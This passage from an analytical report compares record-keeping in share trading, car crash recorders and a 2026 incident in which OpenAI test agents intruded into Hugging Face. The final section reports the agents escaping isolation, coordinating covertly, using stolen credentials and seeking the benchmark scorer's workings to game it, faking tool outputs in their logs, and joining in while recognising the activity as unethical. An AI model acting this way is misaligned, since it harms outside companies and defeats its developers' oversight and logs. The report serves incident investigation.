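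The regulator can also see that the algorithm cancelled part of the order and then did nothing for more than eleven minutes, but not why. The reports would be the same whether the price fell below a limit in the algorithm's settings, a forecast changed, a data feed failed, or an employee pressed a pause button.

In Europe, field 59 would add the identifying code of the algorithm that made the choice. Field 57 would be blank, since the fund decided to sell. The regulator could check whether the same algorithm had paused on other orders. If it always paused after a sharp price fall, that would be decent evidence of a built-in rule. The regulator would need the firm's program code, settings and internal logs to confirm it.

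The failure of Knight Capital in 2012 shows how much an investigation can depend on those internal records. On 1 August, the US broker's software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Trading records could show the orders but not their cause, which was how Knight had updated its software. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that handled orders. On the eighth, a setting that the new code used for a different purpose activated an old function that nobody had removed. According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the old function before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

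### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, and some shares sold for as little as a cent.

The crash was over within about half an hour. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published preliminary findings twelve days later (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). The final report explaining the crash came out on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*), 147 days after it happened.

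The final report identified a large sale as the trigger. A trader wanted to hedge an existing position by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The trader used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 900 in the next, and if volume rose to 50,000, it would sell 4,500. High volume is often a sign that a market can absorb a large sale, but here much of it came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

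Investigators had much better records for futures than for shares. All E-mini contracts traded on one exchange, which recorded the account behind each trade. Shares traded on many exchanges and inside brokers' own systems. Their audit trails used different formats and did not identify the customers behind orders across the whole market. Blue sheets identified customers but did not yet include trade times (a later rule added them), so they were poorly suited to reconstructing a few minutes of trading. The SEC describes combining these sources as slow, complex and prone to error.

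Even the better records did not show why so many firms had stopped buying, so staff asked the firms. Many said their systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and that people then had to decide whether the data were reliable and how much risk to take. Similarly, airlines that monitor routine flights ask crews for their reasons.

The SEC proposed the audit trail on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. The agency must have been working on the idea already, but the crash gave it a strong example. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. The finished system does not include futures, so investigators of another crash that began in E-mini contracts would still have to combine the audit trail with records from the futures exchange.

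Daly's column about the final report, *The Telltale Trade*, listed the proposed audit trail and automatic trading halts as measures against future flash crashes. The audit trail can only help explain a crash, not stop one as the halts can, because the linked data arrive days later.

It is hard to judge how much time the audit trail would save. SEC staff used its data to study the surge in GameStop shares in January 2021, and could count the accounts trading the stock each day, which rose from under 10,000 to nearly 900,000. Their report took longer than the flash crash report, appearing in October 2021, but it covered a wider subject, and publication time depends on much besides access to data. The audit trail was more clearly useful in 2022, when SEC staff used it to find an alleged $47 million scheme in which a trader tipped off an associate about his employer's upcoming orders.

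### What account-level records added

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017) used the futures exchange's records of all completed E-mini trades on 6 May and the three days before. It sorted 15,422 accounts by their trading behaviour rather than by the firms' own labels. It classified 16 as high-frequency traders, meaning that they traded very often but held few contracts at any time.

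Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these sixteen high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it, contrary to a popular explanation. They found that the sixteen had traded during the crash much as they had on the previous days. The traders first bought some of the large seller's contracts, then sold to return to their usual small holdings, which added to the pressure on prices when few others were buying.

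That finding depended on comparing 6 May with the previous three days. With records from 6 May alone, the researchers could have described what the sixteen accounts did but not judged whether it was unusual. Some safety researchers want logs of an agent's ordinary runs for the same reason.

Researchers could lose access to such data, however. The CFTC suspended its programme for visiting economists after the exchange complained that published studies had drawn on confidential records.

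The paper also had almost no evidence of orders meant to go unfilled, because its data covered completed trades. In February 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, with spoofing the E-mini market for years, including on the day of the crash. British police arrested him that April. His program had placed large sell orders just above the market price and kept moving them so that they would not be filled. According to the authorities, these orders at times made up between 20% and 29% of all visible sell orders in the market that day.

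Sarao had switched the program off shortly before the steepest fall, and economists disagree about how much it contributed. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. The exchange already had the order data and had contacted him about some of his orders before the crash, but investigators had lacked a reason to look for that pattern. The order data could not show his intent. That evidence came from emails in which he asked programmers for features that would stop other traders from filling his orders.

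It took almost five years to bring charges. The five-year retention period in EU law would just have covered that. In 2026, the SEC allowed the operators of the US audit trail to delete data after three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. Brokers have to keep some of the same information for six years, but investigators would have to request it from each firm and link it again.

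### How accurate the reports are

Regulators have found very large numbers of errors in trade reports, often years after they began. The FCA's fines include:

| Firm | Year of fine | Fine | Faulty or missing reports | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch International | 2015 | £13.3 million | 35.2 million | 2007–2014 |
| UBS | 2019 | £27.6 million | 135.8 million | 2007–2017 |
| Goldman Sachs International | 2019 | £34.3 million | 220.2 million | 2007–2017 |
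| Infinox | 2025 | £99,200 | 46,053 | 2022–2023 |
| Sigma Broking | 2025 | £1.1 million | 924,584 | 2018–2023 |

Most of these reports arrived on time but contained wrong details, such as an incorrect client or trading time, or described trades that the firm did not have to report. A regulator that only checked whether reports were coming in would have found little wrong. The fines were also small relative to the number of errors, and Goldman Sachs paid about 16 pence per faulty report.

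The number of fines does not show how common errors are, because regulators investigate only some firms. European derivatives reporting gives a better idea, because a separate EU regulation normally required both sides of a contract to report it, and ESMA could compare the two reports. In its first review of data quality, covering 2020, ESMA found that firms sent about 7% of daily submissions late. It also could not pair about 47% of open contracts with a report from the other side. Many of the unpaired contracts were probably real and roughly as described, but the two firms had failed to use the same identifier or one had failed to report.

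This result is discouraging for AI agent logs. A derivative contract has two known parties, a standard form and a legal duty on both parties to report it, yet regulators still could not match almost half of the reports. When an agent calls another company's tool, the two companies usually have no shared identifier that both must log. But ESMA could measure the problem only because the two parties to each contract reported separately. If only one had reported, the data would have looked cleaner but been no more accurate.

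The US audit trail has nominally lower error rates. Its plan allowed regulators to retire an older order database only once brokers' error rates were below 5% before corrections and 2% after. Actual rates were lower than that, and regulators retired the database in 2021. But at 154 trillion events a year, even one error in a thousand would mean 154 billion errors. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, has fined Citadel Securities $1 million over about 42 billion late or inaccurate order reports.

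In *Webform Comments from Christine Morton*, a member of the public argues to the SEC that the errors reported every month are a reason to keep the audit trail and enforce its rules more strictly. That seems right, since an error nobody can detect is worse than one that appears in a monthly count. But two matching reports can contain the same error, so an error rate based on matching will understate the true rate.

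### Messages that nobody recorded

US brokers must keep business messages for at least three years, but many employees used channels that their firms did not record. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because staff, including senior managers, had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email since at least 2018. JPMorgan kept hardly any of these messages, although it was receiving requests for documents in SEC investigations at the time. It acknowledged that the SEC had lost access to evidence, in some cases permanently.

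The practice was widespread. In September 2022, sixteen firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion. By late 2024, the SEC had charged over 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties, and the CFTC had separately imposed over $1 billion.

These firms archived messages, and the archives could be complete for the channels they covered, but the missing evidence was in channels the firms had not connected. An agent's log could have a similar gap. If two employees decide over WhatsApp to have an agent skip a check, and one of them then types only "proceed", the log will contain the instruction but not the reason for it. A rule about what agent logs must contain would not help much with this.

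### The dispute over the audit trail

Critics have attacked the audit trail's cost and its collection of personal data. In 2016, the SEC estimated that running it would cost $55.8 million a year. The original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The operators cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million by reducing storage, processing and search functions, but that is still almost three times the SEC's estimate.

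The exchanges had little reason to control this spending if brokers paid for it. In 2023, the SEC approved a funding plan under which exchanges could pass their share of the costs on to brokers. Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, sued. In July 2025, a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's approval, finding that the agency had not justified letting the exchanges pass on all their costs and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The ruling left the audit trail in operation.

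The SEC maintains that it has authority to require the audit trail. In March 2026, it approved a new plan that splits the costs equally among the exchanges, buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers. Exchanges may not directly pass on their share to their members through a new fee. The power to bill brokers ends in March 2028. Opponents have already challenged this plan in court too.

The privacy objection is that a single database would let the government track the trades of millions of people who are not suspected of anything, and would attract hackers. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Randall, 2026) quotes the ASA's chief executive calling the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC has largely accepted this argument. It stopped requiring Social Security numbers in 2020, and in January 2026 it ended the collection of names, addresses and birth years.

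Regulators can still follow one unnamed customer across brokers. A broker converts the customer's social security or tax number into a code, and a separate system converts that code into a second one, which is the same at every broker. This is less reliable for foreign customers, who may have several identity documents and therefore several codes. To learn who a customer is, an investigator must send the brokers a manual request, because blue sheets include neither the second code nor the brokers' account codes from the audit trail. Leaving customers unnamed protects ordinary investors but slows investigations. A similar system could work for the users of AI agents.

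The securities industry's main trade group, SIFMA, accepts the need for an audit trail but objects to how the exchanges have run it. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* attributes insular decision-making and large cost overruns to flaws in the audit trail's funding and governance. FINRA has complained that four groups of exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes on the governing committee. SEC chairman Paul Atkins agreed that the system needed more than cost cuts and told the committee's chair so in August (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*).

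On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail. Exchanges and brokers would send the SEC largely the same data as now, and Congress would pay for the system through the SEC's budget. SIFMA (2026) supports the proposal, and so does the ASA, even though the database would then belong directly to the government. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has not said when it will decide.

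The EU is also looking for savings. ESMA's *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting under Art. 26* (2025) reviewed the standards for transaction reports and order records. At the same time, ESMA launched a wider inquiry into whether it could combine MiFIR reporting with the regimes for derivatives and securities lending. Firms often report the same trade under more than one of these regimes, in different formats.

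In the UK, the FCA proposed in November 2025 to cut the fields in a transaction report from 65 to 52 and drop foreign exchange derivatives, to save firms more than £100 million a year. A 2026 FCA legal instrument amends the definitions behind the regime, apparently from April 2028. The FCA also proposed that firms that discover old mistakes correct only the last three years of reports instead of five. Under that rule, a firm that found ten years of errors, as UBS and Goldman Sachs did, would leave seven years of errors in the regulator's data.

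## Vehicle crash recorders and automated driving

Cars offer a closer comparison with AI agents than aircraft or share trading, because investigators have used legally regulated crash recorders to investigate crashes in which software was driving. The recorders showed how the cars had moved but almost nothing about the software. Investigators learned about the software mainly from data that the manufacturers had chosen to keep.

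### Three kinds of mandated record

An event data recorder is usually part of the module that fires a car's airbags. Part 563 of the US federal vehicle regulations sets out what a recorder must store but does not require a car to have one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, estimates in *Event Data Recorders* (2024) that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a compliant recorder.

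The rule lists 15 compulsory items, including speed, accelerator position and braking. The recorder has had to store those three twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. Researchers at Virginia Tech found that this five-second recording missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 64% of crashes at intersections, 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. In December 2024 NHTSA therefore extended the period to 20 seconds and raised the rate to ten samples a second.

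Manufacturers had until September 2027 to comply, but objected that some recorders would need more memory and backup power. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) moved the start to September 2028, when a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply. Full compliance is required by September 2031. NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, but worried that some companies would switch off their recorders to avoid breaking the rule, which they could legally do because the recorders are voluntary.

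None of the required data items shows whether driving software was in control. After NHTSA proposed the longer recordings in 2022, several organisations asked it to add such data, but NHTSA said in the 2024 rule that this was outside the rule's scope.

UN Regulation 157 requires a record of whether the driver or the car was in control. The regulation, adopted in 2020, covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else, as long as the driver can take over when asked. These cars need a separate "data storage system for automated driving", which makes a time-stamped entry when the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, has a severe failure or detects a collision. Some entries also give a reason, such as the driver turning the wheel.

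Suppose an automated car hits a stationary van. Its record might show that the automated driving system switched on at 18:04:10, began an emergency manoeuvre at 18:31:52 and detected a collision at 18:31:54. An investigator would know that the software was driving, but not whether it had detected the van late or misidentified it.

The UN working group on these recorders had a broader aim. Doherty's *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (2021) describes data that could "establish the cause of any crash". The group later told its parent committee that the main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulations. More recent guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, would add continuous data around a collision, including sensor information. By 2026 the group had moved this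 guidance into the text of a wider UN regulation on automated driving.

The third record is a report written after the crash. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if driving automation was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. An amendment in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and eased other duties, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

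A company can report only the crashes it knows about. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports on partly automated cars by December 2025, about 85% of the total, while no other carmaker had submitted more than 99. Tesla's cars transmit crash data to the company. Ford learned of one fatal crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of another after about a month, when the NTSB asked about it. Comparing safety by these totals would therefore penalise the company best at detecting its own crashes.

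### Tempe: what the company's logs added

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The Volvo's factory modules recorded between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, most of which Uber's system had also stored. The module for Volvo's driver assistance features contained no data about them, because they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

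Uber gave investigators data covering the whole trip and a playback of what the sensors had detected. The NTSB used them to reconstruct how the software had interpreted Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
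| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

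No event data recorder could have produced this table, but to explain the crash, investigators also needed to know how Uber had designed the software. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it was concerned false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

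Uber's logs also helped investigators check the human operator's account. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and her phone records showed that she had been streaming a television programme. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators were among the contributing factors.

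Uber made extensive changes to its system after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). It also ran the recorded sensor data through the revised software and told the NTSB that the new version would have detected Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking half a second later. Uber could run this test only because it had kept the raw sensor data as well as the software's decisions. Volvo simulated how its own braking system, which was disabled during the crash, would have responded, and the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Both companies had an interest in the results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

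### Williston and San Antonio: what the mandated recorder left out

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control, was on. The car had no compliant event data recorder. It stored other data, but no commercial tool could read them, so the NTSB depended on Tesla to convert them into usable measurements.

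Those data showed that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky. The NTSB found that the system was not designed to identify crossing traffic. It blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too heavily on Autopilot, and said Tesla's design had allowed that overreliance.

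A compliant recorder would have added little to the investigation of a Ford crash in San Antonio on 24 February 2024. The Ford was using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road, when it hit a stationary car, killing its driver. The Ford's event data recorder showed a speed of 74.7 mph and no braking or evasive steering. The NTSB writes that, without Ford's help, investigators could not have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

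The most useful evidence came from a module that tracked the driver's eyes. In the five seconds before the crash, he looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds in total, but the module recorded that the software had classified him as attentive. Because Ford kept both the eye movements and the software's classification, investigators could see that the classification was wrong. An AI agent's log would similarly be more useful if it included both what a tool returned and what the agent concluded from it.

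Voluntary records have gaps too. The main BlueCruise module, which should have stored camera images and what the sensors had detected, recorded nothing about the San Antonio crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not establish why the data was missing. In a second fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia a week later, the module worked but was designed to store only the last two seconds before impact.

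### A recommendation without a rule

In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand automated control systems in a crash. It asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles and to ensure that investigators could readily obtain the data. The department passed its part to NHTSA, according to NHTSA (2018), but no requirement followed. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* blames "inaction" by the department and NHTSA for inconsistent data that hinder investigations.

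In March 2026 the NTSB recommended more specifically that new cars with partial automation record whether the system was available, whether it was on or had blocked an attempt to turn it on, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults. Two months later, NHTSA published its rule delaying the 20-second recordings and again added no automation data. It said Congress had told it to decide how long recorders should run, not to add data on automated driving, and that a recorder like the UN's would need a separate rule. NHTSA is helping to draft the wider UN regulation and says it will have to consider adopting it if the United States votes for it.

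The FAA issued its rule on rudder data a little over two years after the NTSB's 1995 letter, but the United States still has no equivalent rule for driving software nine years after the NTSB's 2017 recommendations. Even the data on the NTSB's new list would not be enough to reconstruct the Tempe table, because the list's minimum items cover the state of the system but not what the software detected or how it classified an object. Regulators could add those items, but a common format for them would be harder to write than one for speed or braking because each manufacturer's software represents the road differently.

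### When the manufacturer controls the data

An event data recorder stores little data, but people outside the manufacturer can read it. US law makes this data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and Part 563 requires manufacturers to make a tool for reading it commercially available. Neither rule covers the much richer data on a manufacturer's servers. An airline must hand over its flight recorder after a serious accident, but two cases show how much can depend on a car company's candour.

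On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise had video and sensor data of the whole incident. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, used the data to show that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, as it was designed to do after one.

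Regulators had a harder time learning what had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not shown it the dragging, but Cruise said it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported that staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not mentioned it aloud, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

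Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA left out the dragging as well. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. The underlying data were good enough to expose the omission, but NHTSA's order had required Cruise to submit a report about the crash and not the data.

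In the second case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs spent years trying to obtain the data. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove past the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. Within minutes the car sent a file of crash data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the file. Their expert then examined the car's Autopilot computer and found traces of the upload, and Tesla located the file on its servers.

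The plaintiffs argued that the file showed Autopilot had detected the SUV and a pedestrian, and accused Tesla of hiding it. Tesla's lawyers said the company had handled the data clumsily but had not deliberately concealed them. Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame for the crash because he was reaching for a dropped phone and pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

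The plaintiffs could prove the file had existed because their expert could still examine the car's computer. Someone harmed by an AI agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers would have no such computer to examine.

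## Agent incidents of 2026: which records answered which questions

Agents running on OpenAI's servers broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face could not examine those servers, and at first it did not know whose agents had broken in. It could still reconstruct much of what the agents had done, partly because they had left some of their logs on another company's machine.

The intrusion arose from OpenAI's test of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not plan to release. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program and prove that it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a "flag". OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about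 1,200 of them instead exchanged messages through a shared software repository, and that about 700 took part in the intrusion. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them work on its premises and read many of its records.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the company locked the agents out. By then the company had a log of more than 17,000 events, which it used AI agents to analyse in hours rather than the days this would normally have taken. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands in the log, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. The company worked out a timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had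 touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used.

Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The animated version gives the exact number as 17,613. The agents had used a code sandbox outside both companies as a base. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from the sandbox and then matched these with its own platform's logs.

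The sandbox logs contained the agents' commands, and the platform logs contained evidence of what those commands did. The NTSB wanted flight recorders to store both the pilot's input and the control surface's movement for much the same reason. But Hugging Face got only some of the sandbox logs, and it was lucky to get any.

The reconstruction showed that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, whose names suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a related benchmark. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). The article also quotes Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who worked on the account. He pointed out that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the result. Carreira took this as a sign that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is reasonable, although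 someone planning to do damage might also simulate it first.

On 16 July, Hugging Face had thousands of recorded events but did not know who was running the agents, and it offered no motive. After OpenAI disclosed that the agents were taking a test, Hugging Face concluded, "as far as we were able to infer", that the agents' goal was to steal the benchmark's solutions. It based this inference on the disclosure as well as the logs.

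### What the chain of thought added

Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' chains of thought, reached a different conclusion about the motive. Before the intrusion, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they had little use for stolen answers. Their chains of thought show that the agents assumed OpenAI's scorer would also read each transcript and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They turned to Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked.

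The assumption was wrong because, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Hugging Face could not have discovered this mistake from its own logs or the commands in the sandbox.

How to prevent such incidents depends on the agents' motive. Keeping the solutions off the internet would guard against stolen answers, but it would not deter agents looking for information about the scorer. Removing impossible tasks from the benchmark might do more, since those tasks had led most of the agents to look for a way to cheat.

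OpenAI had access to the same reasoning text, but its technical report still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. With 700 agents involved, both motives were probably present. Wijk and colleagues' explanation seems stronger for the agents that coordinated the work, because it accounts for why they kept going when they already had the flags.

The chain of thought also contained evidence that the agents recognised a problem with the intrusion. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical, but expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. An action log would show that the agents joined in, but not that they had recognised a problem. However, a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's reasoning faithfully.

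Investigators needed both the prompts and the message board to find out who had authorised the intrusion. ExploitGym's instructions limited each agent to the specified weakness, but the agents gave one another assignments on the board. While active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments there, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have taken such messages for instructions. This could be because OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, but that question was outside the investigation's agreed scope.

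The names on the board were weak evidence of who had written what, because any agent could post under any name. One agent admitted in a post that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents later began signing their messages cryptographically, but only 429 of more than 60,000 messages carried a signature. The investigators established authorship by tracing messages to the transcripts of the agents that had sent them.

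### Gaps in a very full record

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). No mandate requires nearly this much, yet the investigators still had problems with almost every property listed in Section 1.

Coverage depended on how OpenAI chose the transcripts. It first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the investigators' third visit it supplied 1,196, found with a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report after each return visit. Until the third visit, for example, they had thought that "PHASEONE", an agent's name, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects.

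They tested the larger set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts lacked short stretches, so they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity. They could run this test because the repository's record was separate from the transcripts. With the transcripts alone, they would have had no good way to estimate what was missing, as Zhao's proof would predict.

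The transcripts recorded timing poorly by the standards of aviation or trading. They gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. The estimates seem to have been good, since both reports say that an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 UTC on 10 July. The reports differ on the number of credentials, with Wijk and colleagues counting two and OpenAI counting 14.

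At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. A transcript records what an agent did until it stopped, but the reason it stopped may be in the logs of the system that ran it.

The two reports appear to conflict on the integrity of the records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked the recorded output of a tool. The fakes they found were all small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts that OpenAI handed over. If they are the same, OpenAI's statement is wrong. As in Dai and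 colleagues' experiment, a cryptographic seal would not have exposed the fakes.

Wijk and colleagues also had far more material than they could read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, analyse most of it using roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. It produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that took the investigators some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. Few companies could afford an analysis on this scale, and a regulator that received the same transcripts would also have to choose between reading a small sample and trusting a model.

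The public sees less than the investigators did. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the chain of thought. The investigators paraphrased the other passages they cited. Their account of the motive depends on the chain of thought, so outside readers have to trust their reading of it.

Outside investigators found another record using only public information. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, describes more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that the agents had left in public web links. The investigators reassembled these pieces and learned, among other things, that the agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings and said it duplicated items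 the company already had, but the company had not known about this list of links. The links had been publicly accessible for more than two months.

### Records of other runs

Comparing the incident with runs in which nothing went wrong helped OpenAI look for causes in the test's design and the model's training. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is strong evidence that impossible or nearly impossible tasks contributed to the incident, and it could not have come from the logs of the intrusion alone.

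OpenAI also searched the reasoning text from millions of past training and evaluation runs. In one of the training runs behind the prototype, agents increasingly probed the infrastructure around them. Unauthorised communication between agents did not become much more common, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded such behaviour. Ezell and colleagues class such causes as system factors, and in this case only the developer had the records to study them. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so they could not check OpenAI's account.

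OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on whether the incident could happen again. It reports that models attempt to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they run with the scaffolding and standing instructions of its products. Like Uber after the Tempe crash, OpenAI was testing its own remedy. Wijk and colleagues could not run the prototype, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either, because the company had locked the model away for safety. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from replaying the incident on the model mainly responsible for it.

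### Warnings that nobody connected

OpenAI had records of similar behaviour well before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. The table shows what followed, according to OpenAI's report.

| Date | What someone noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run that is using the repository as a message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
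| 5 July | After the repository fails, responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI takes it offline, replaces it and resumes the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by unidentified AI agents | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI investigates and stops the ExploitGym runs |
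| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies compare their evidence |

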